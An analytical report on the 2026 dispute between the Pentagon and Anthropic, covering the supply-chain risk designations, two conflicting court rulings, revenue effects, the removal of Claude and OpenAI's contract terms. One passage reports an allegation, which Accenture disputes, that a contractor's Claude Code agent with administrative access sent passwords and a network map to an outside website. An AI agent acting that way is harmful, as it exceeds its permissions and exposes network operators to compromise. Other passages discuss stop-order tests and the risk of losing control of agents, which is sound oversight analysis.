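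The argument is weaker as a reason to single out Anthropic, since every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The department can reply that Anthropic's declared limits make refusals more likely in the areas the department cares about. But a declared limit is easier to plan around than a hidden one. A commander who knows that a supplier objects to autonomous weapons can buy a different model for that job.

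Ordinary purchasing rules might also have been enough to remove Claude. The government said these rules would not cover cases where Anthropic was a subcontractor and its model might arrive inside another company's product. Lin answered that existing rules already restrict subcontracts with barred companies, but the rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf items, and a widely sold model might count as one. The government's point was therefore stronger than she allowed, even though Michael had not mentioned it in his memorandum.

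### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts on March 9 because each had its own process for judicial review. Judge Lin ruled for the company on August 27, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against it on September 25.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by | Judge Lin | Judges Katsas and Rao, with Judge Henderson dissenting |
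| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, or acts that "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction, or acts that "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Bad motive | Needed | Not needed |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism | The department excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term |
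| Due process | Violated; no notice or chance to respond beforehand | Satisfied by prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision |
| Result | Designation struck down; agencies barred from carrying out Trump's order | Exclusion from defense work stands |

Much of the disagreement about the designations is over the meaning of a few words. Lin read § 3252 as covering covert acts such as hiding malicious code, and she saw nothing covert in a company openly refusing a contract term. Section 4713 is broader. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted Anthropic's training of restrictions into Claude as manipulation of the product's design and operation. In a passage that Anthropic's later petition quotes, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so the company's reasons did not matter.

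On this reading, the word would cover every developer, because training a model means arranging how it behaves. The law's limits would then have to come from its other requirements, such as the secretary's finding that exclusion is necessary for national security.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected to that breadth. At the May hearing, she had said she did not see "any evidence of maliciousness", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In her dissent, she wrote that Congress meant the law for threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for a US company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat".

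The courts also disagreed about the Constitution, which the wording of the two laws doesn't explain. There is good evidence for each court's view on retaliation. Hegseth delivered his ultimatum in a private meeting two days before Amodei's public refusal, and he tied it to the contract clause. That supports the appeals court's view, although the Pentagon and Anthropic had already been arguing in the press for weeks.

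Hegseth announced the designation in a post that accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael's memorandum cited the company's conduct in the press as one reason its risk level had risen. The government also told Lin's court that it feared secret changes to the model regardless of its contractual rights. Lin concluded that Anthropic could not have escaped the measures just by signing.

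The courts may have disagreed partly because they were judging different sets of government actions. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) in the D.C. Circuit challenged only the § 4713 notice. Lin also had to consider Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's order to contractors, which are much harder to explain as a dispute over one clause.

Lin thought the government's other actions cast doubt on its stated fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened in a single meeting both to declare Claude essential to national security and to declare Anthropic a risk to it. Officials later discussed working with the company on Mythos, its newest model. A department can need a product and still distrust its maker, so these positions are not entirely contradictory. But they fit badly with a fear of sabotage, since a department would not force a suspected saboteur to keep supplying software.

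The courts also took different views of procedure. Before using § 3252, the secretary must consider less drastic measures and explain to Congress why they would not be enough. Lin found no sign that he had considered any. The department's rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the same time. Anthropic did not see the reasoning until after it sued, so it could not explain earlier that it had no access to installed models.

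In the other case, Hegseth had declared an urgent national security interest, which let him act before hearing from the company. The majority treated any procedural failings as harmless because an earlier hearing would not have changed his decision. That may well be true, but it is an odd excuse, since it would cover any official who had already made up his mind. Supporters of the ruling can answer that the department did reconsider, and kept the designation in June.

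#### The petition for rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. It also argued that the ruling conflicted with the court's own due process precedents. In August the same court had held that the department should have notified the Chinese company Hesai before listing it as a Chinese military company.

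The Trump administration opposed the request for the D.C. Circuit to rehear the Anthropic suit on November 18. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports the administration's view that the case raises no legal question of broad importance. The full court had not announced a decision by then.

Until it does, contractors have to follow the ruling against Anthropic. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises them to treat the § 4713 exclusion as fully in force, regardless of the California case. Lin's injunction still protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies from Trump's order, though each agency may lawfully choose another supplier.

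### What the penalties could cost

Losing the Pentagon contract would barely have hurt Anthropic. The 2025 agreement had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year at most. In February 2026 the company said that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year:

$100 million ÷ $14 billion ≈ 0.7%

Anthropic stood to lose far more from its other business than from the contract. It told Lin's court that if all the measures stood, it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and related customers. It expected its total revenue for 2026 to fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the most it could earn from the contract in a year, and about 14% of its stated annual revenue rate.

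These are the company's own forecasts, and it had a strong incentive to make them large. The confirmed damage is smaller. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the measures. A partner that had been spending millions of dollars a year on Claude switched to a rival for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the spring. Lin gave this little weight because she had suspended the measures on March 26, less than four weeks after they began.

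The D.C. Circuit was less impressed by the figures. In April it refused to suspend the § 4713 exclusion and described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports. That description fits an exclusion from defense work better than it fits Hegseth's order to contractors. Developers now have two very different estimates of what a refusal might cost, and the larger one depends on measures that a court has struck down.

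### Whether pressure on the military version reaches the civilian one

The government did not ask Anthropic to change the model the public uses. The company already had separate terms for the department, and it could have accepted the "any lawful use" clause without changing the weights of its commercial model. Civilian customers also have their own reasons to want a cautious model. There is no public evidence that any developer has made its civilian model less cautious because of the designation.

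The pressure could still affect civilian models through agencies that buy the ordinary commercial version, as the CDC did. The government used that version's refusals as evidence against Anthropic, so a developer that sells one version to everyone now has some reason to train it to refuse less. The developer could make a separate version for government instead, but that costs money, and a small company may find it easier to make its only model refuse less.

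Fewer refusals would mainly increase the risk of misuse. They might also make people more likely to lose control of a model, but OpenAI's experiments on models without refusal training gave mixed results.

A greater danger for control may be that developers say less about what their models can't do. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare was partly a warning that Claude was not reliable enough for it. If such a warning can help get a company designated, the next developer may not disclose its doubts, and a hospital that runs the same model would not be warned either. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies said the measures could discourage open debate among the people who best understand the technology.

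Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a group allied with Trump used Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier models against the company in urging the court not to rehear the case.

According to the majority in the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views. By that reasoning, a company could accept the term and still publish every fault it finds. But its lawyers will also have read Hegseth's post, and they may advise it to say less.

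Developers might instead separate the two versions more thoroughly, with few refusals in the military one and the usual caution in the civilian one. This would protect civilian safeguards from Pentagon pressure, but it would also make experience with the civilian version a poorer guide to how the military version behaves.

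## What developers can withhold from the government

A developer has bargaining power until the government can replace its model. Hegseth could exclude Anthropic by signing an order, but no other model was ready to take over Claude's work on classified networks. The Defense Department needed about seven months to stop using Claude after he ordered its removal.

### Where the power comes from

Anthropic's early bargaining power came mostly from a lack of alternatives to Claude. *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company had turned down contractors who worked for federal law enforcement agencies because its usage policy forbade domestic surveillance. Two senior officials complained that Claude was sometimes the only top-tier model cleared for top secret work.

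Some of this scarcity came from slow security approvals rather than a shortage of good models, and it didn't last. In late February 2026, xAI became the second company approved for classified settings, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). By May the department had signed up eight companies.

Anthropic can't switch off a copy of Claude Gov that the department has installed, but it can refuse to supply the next model. According to Vincent, Emil Michael told reporters that the leading model changes every month and "maybe every week". If he is right, an installed copy will soon fall behind. The department would also miss the corrections that come with newer versions.

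Refusals trained into a model's weights work even on networks the developer's engineers can't see, but they can also backfire. The D.C. Circuit counted Anthropic's trained-in restrictions as grounds for exclusion, although the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The developers also employ most of the people who know how the models were built. The department wants some of these employees to work beside its own staff, but they can object or resign.

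Finally, developers get most of their money from civilians, and one as well funded as Anthropic can afford to lose a defense contract. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, while the Pentagon still called it a supply chain risk. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, puts the amount Anthropic raised at $81.3 billion, about 400 times the ceiling of its Pentagon agreement.

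### How long it took to remove Claude

The order issued in early March gave the department's offices and contractors 180 days to remove Anthropic's technology, starting with systems for nuclear weapons and missile defense. Only the chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could grant an exemption, and only for critical missions with "no viable alternative", according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Contractors had to certify that they had complied, which a government contracts lawyer thought most would find very hard. Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon* explains that they might not know whether their software contained open-source code from Anthropic.

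The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth announced the phase-out, and the military was using Claude in the campaign. In mid-March the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

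Many users didn't want to stop using Claude. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) describes staff who delayed switching or expected the dispute to pass. Others went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. The head of one contractor predicted that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

Replacing Claude was harder for companies that had built it more deeply into their products. Palantir had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build many of the prompts and workflows in Maven, so it couldn't just connect a different model. Smaller firms had an easier time. Within days of the ban, ten defense startups backed by one investor had cut back their use of Claude for military work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

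Accounts of the final months conflict. In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September Michael said that Maven had switched months earlier. But several people told the BBC that Claude was still part of Maven, and that the military had used it against Iran as late as the last week of September, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. The same article includes the department's October 5 statement that it had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Maven can run more than one model, so Michael may have meant that its main work had moved to other models, while the BBC's sources were describing the work Claude still did.

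On either account, the department missed its own September 1 deadline by about a month. It still finished much sooner than the contractor had predicted, and did so during a war. The dependence was therefore real but temporary. Seven months is only a rough measure of that dependence, because some staff were waiting for a settlement. Anthropic had also offered to help with the move, so nobody knows how a hostile departure would have gone.

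#### What remained

In a CNBC interview on November 20, Michael was asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He said it wasn't using Claude for "war activities", supply chain work or the things Anthropic refuses to do, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which quotes the interview. His answer is narrower than the October statement and leaves room for other uses.

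Excluding a supplier doesn't necessarily keep its product out, either. In October WIRED alleged that an Accenture contractor had connected a personal Claude Code agent to an unclassified Pentagon system that several intelligence agencies used. The agent reportedly had administrative access for about two months and appears to have sent passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* also reports Accenture's reply that an independent investigation found the allegations without merit. If they are true, a civilian product ran on a military network with broad permissions and without any of the department's tests.

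### Mythos and the designation

Some officials wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, while others were removing Claude. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use Mythos, which is unusually good at finding software security flaws, for defensive work. The company had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access to the model. The US District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, whose secretary had declared Anthropic a national security risk a month earlier.

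One of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon employees used Mythos models throughout the dispute. In May Michael said that Mythos's ability to find and patch vulnerabilities made it "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. There is a reasonable case for treating it separately, since a model that can find security flaws in military networks is worth having even from a supplier the department distrusts, particularly if an enemy might soon have something similar.

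But Mythos also shows the limits of excluding a developer. The government could do without Claude once other models were good enough, but it then wanted Mythos, a newer model, for its abilities. Anthropic offered Mythos without having to threaten to withhold it, and committed resources to securing critical software at no cost to its national security customers. This may have helped its standing more than a refusal would have. By late September President Trump was meeting Amodei at the White House and praising him in public.

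### OpenAI's agreement, clause by clause

OpenAI published extracts from its classified contract on February 28, 2026, and added language on March 2. It also listed three "red lines", which are more absolute than the contract: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a "social credit" system.

It starts by allowing use for "all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. Everything after that is either an exception or a reminder of an existing rule.

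The contract bars the department from using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the ban depends on other rules. Directive 3000.09, which the contract cites, sets conditions for autonomous weapons but doesn't prohibit them. Similarly, the clause on high-stakes decisions covers only those that already need a human's approval.

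The original surveillance clause listed the Fourth Amendment and several intelligence laws, and barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. That wording might have allowed a monitoring program with a few constraints. Another clause rules out use for domestic law enforcement except where the law allows it.

The March amendment goes further and bars deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including with personal data the government has bought. Existing law is arguably weakest on purchased data, which was close to the center of Anthropic's dispute. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reports, citing one unnamed source, that the department's last offer would have required Anthropic to allow analysis of Americans' location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers. If the source is right, the department gave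 OpenAI a protection that it had refused Anthropic days earlier.

The amendment bars the system from being "intentionally used" for domestic surveillance. That wording might not cover a loss of control in which an agent collected more about Americans than its user intended, which was one of Anthropic's worries about Claude.

OpenAI also says the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, so that a later change in the law wouldn't loosen it. The published extracts specify a dated version only of the weapons directive. They cite the surveillance laws by name alone, so a government lawyer could argue that the contract means those laws as amended.

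#### The safeguards and the right to leave

OpenAI's strongest claim is that, beyond those clauses, it has full discretion over its safeguards, cleared staff "in the loop", and the right to end the contract if the government breaks it. It argues that a usage policy protects less because the developer cannot check whether the government follows it, and Anthropic indeed had no way to check with Claude Gov. OpenAI could also cut off the service because it runs its model in the cloud, while Anthropic could only have stopped supplying new models.

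These rights are harder to verify than the clauses. OpenAI describes its discretion over safeguards as part of the agreement, but the contract language it published doesn't include it. It is also unclear from the extracts whether OpenAI could keep blocking a lawful use that its classifiers had stopped. That power would be the kind of veto that Hegseth said no supplier would ever hold, but without it OpenAI would not have full discretion over safeguards.

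Termination is also difficult, because OpenAI would have to discover the breach, prove it if the government disagreed, and risk the treatment Anthropic received. A threat to leave is more believable when several developers would leave together.

Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. He wrote the memo within hours of losing the business to a rival and before the March amendment, so it is a poor guide to the final text. Anthropic's underlying criticism, that the law allows too much surveillance, is stronger because a clause requiring the government to obey the law doesn't address it.

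Michael replied that law and policy already barred mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing". Even a contract that only repeats those rules has some value, because it would let a supplier withdraw if the government broke them. The amendment on purchased data seems to be the only part of the published wording that clearly adds to the law.

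### The terms Google and xAI accepted

Google and xAI had agreed to let the department use their models in any lawful scenario by the time Trump ordered agencies to drop Claude, according to Michigan Public. Google's later classified agreement reportedly has similar wording. Neither company seems to have published its contract, so it isn't known whether either obtained anything like OpenAI's surveillance amendment or control over safeguards.

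OpenAI asked the department to offer every developer the same terms it gave OpenAI. If the department did so, Google and xAI may have the same protections. They may also have accepted weaker ones, and the public has no way to tell which.

### Staff, court briefs and former officials

Employees of other AI companies supported Anthropic. The Russian technology site ITZine's *Пентагон исключил Anthropic из списка подрядчиков и откажется от Claude за полгода* mentions protests and petitions by Google and OpenAI staff in February. In March, employees of both companies, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit. So did groups of retired senior officers, 149 former judges, technology trade associations and Catholic theologians, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

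It is hard to show that any of this changed the outcome. The D.C. Circuit ruled against Anthropic anyway. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended Anthropic on television on February 27 and said most of the field shared its red lines, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. OpenAI reached its own deal the same day and strengthened the surveillance clause three days later. Pressure from staff may have been one reason for the change, but OpenAI said only that it wanted to make its principles clear.

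The defense establishment also influences the companies. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security strategic initiatives, was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense. Business Standard reports that in November 2026 OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the Army, to advise its leadership and partners on using AI in national security.

People like these know which safeguards a commander could accept and whom to call when an agent misbehaves. They may also bring the customer's priorities into the company, and a developer that depends on their contacts may be slower to refuse a request. The department was planning a working group with leaders from the AI developers and cloud providers, where each side could press the other. The public can see little of what happens through any of these channels.

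### Whether this power makes losing control less likely

Only part of what Anthropic withheld concerned loss of control, since mass surveillance ordered by an official is misuse. The ban on autonomous warfare is more relevant to loss of control because Anthropic thought Claude was too unreliable for a job in which people might not be able to correct a mistake in time.

Refusing a government request helps only if no less careful developer accepts it. If four developers have suitable models and each independently has an even chance of refusing a particular use, all four will refuse in one case out of 16. In practice, developers watch each other, and the penalties against Anthropic gave the others a reason to accept. The government would have found a joint refusal much harder to punish.

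A refusal can temporarily increase the risk. The department had to move wartime work from a model its staff knew to models they were still testing. One contractor said that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. Workflows written for one model may fail in unexpected ways with another. A rushed replacement is a bad time to discover a new model's faults, though there is no public evidence that this change caused an accident.

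Conditions on how the department runs a model seem more promising than bans on particular uses. A developer could make its next model available only if the customer keeps logs, tests whether agents obey an order to stop, and reports serious failures. These conditions don't prevent any lawful mission, and commanders have their own reasons to want them. OpenAI's arrangement comes closest to this approach. Its contractual bans are weaker than Anthropic's, but it may have had a better means of stopping a runaway agent, since its staff and classifiers might notice one that Anthropic could never have seen in Claude Gov. OpenAI's record at Hugging Face is a reason for caution, because its staff missed warnings there about agents on the company's own systems.

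### Who should decide

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's exclusion while the case continued. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said at the time that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reports. Officials had raised a similar worry in 2025, when they suspected Anthropic of applying vague rules according to its politics. Even people who agree with Amodei's limits may not like those set by another chief executive.

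The objection is strongest against a company that can interrupt an operation or that builds hidden limits into a model, and weaker against one that states its limits in advance and declines to sell. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions. Companies that agree to everything are also making a political choice. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, publicly sided with the administration and wrote that Anthropic "hates Western Civilization".

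Congress could settle much of this by deciding what the military may do with purchased data and which weapons need a person's approval. Developers would then have less reason to write their own rules. OpenAI said in July that companies should help inform such decisions, "not make them alone", and it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Until Congress passes such a law, terms that allow "all lawful purposes" leave these decisions largely to the department that wants to use the model.
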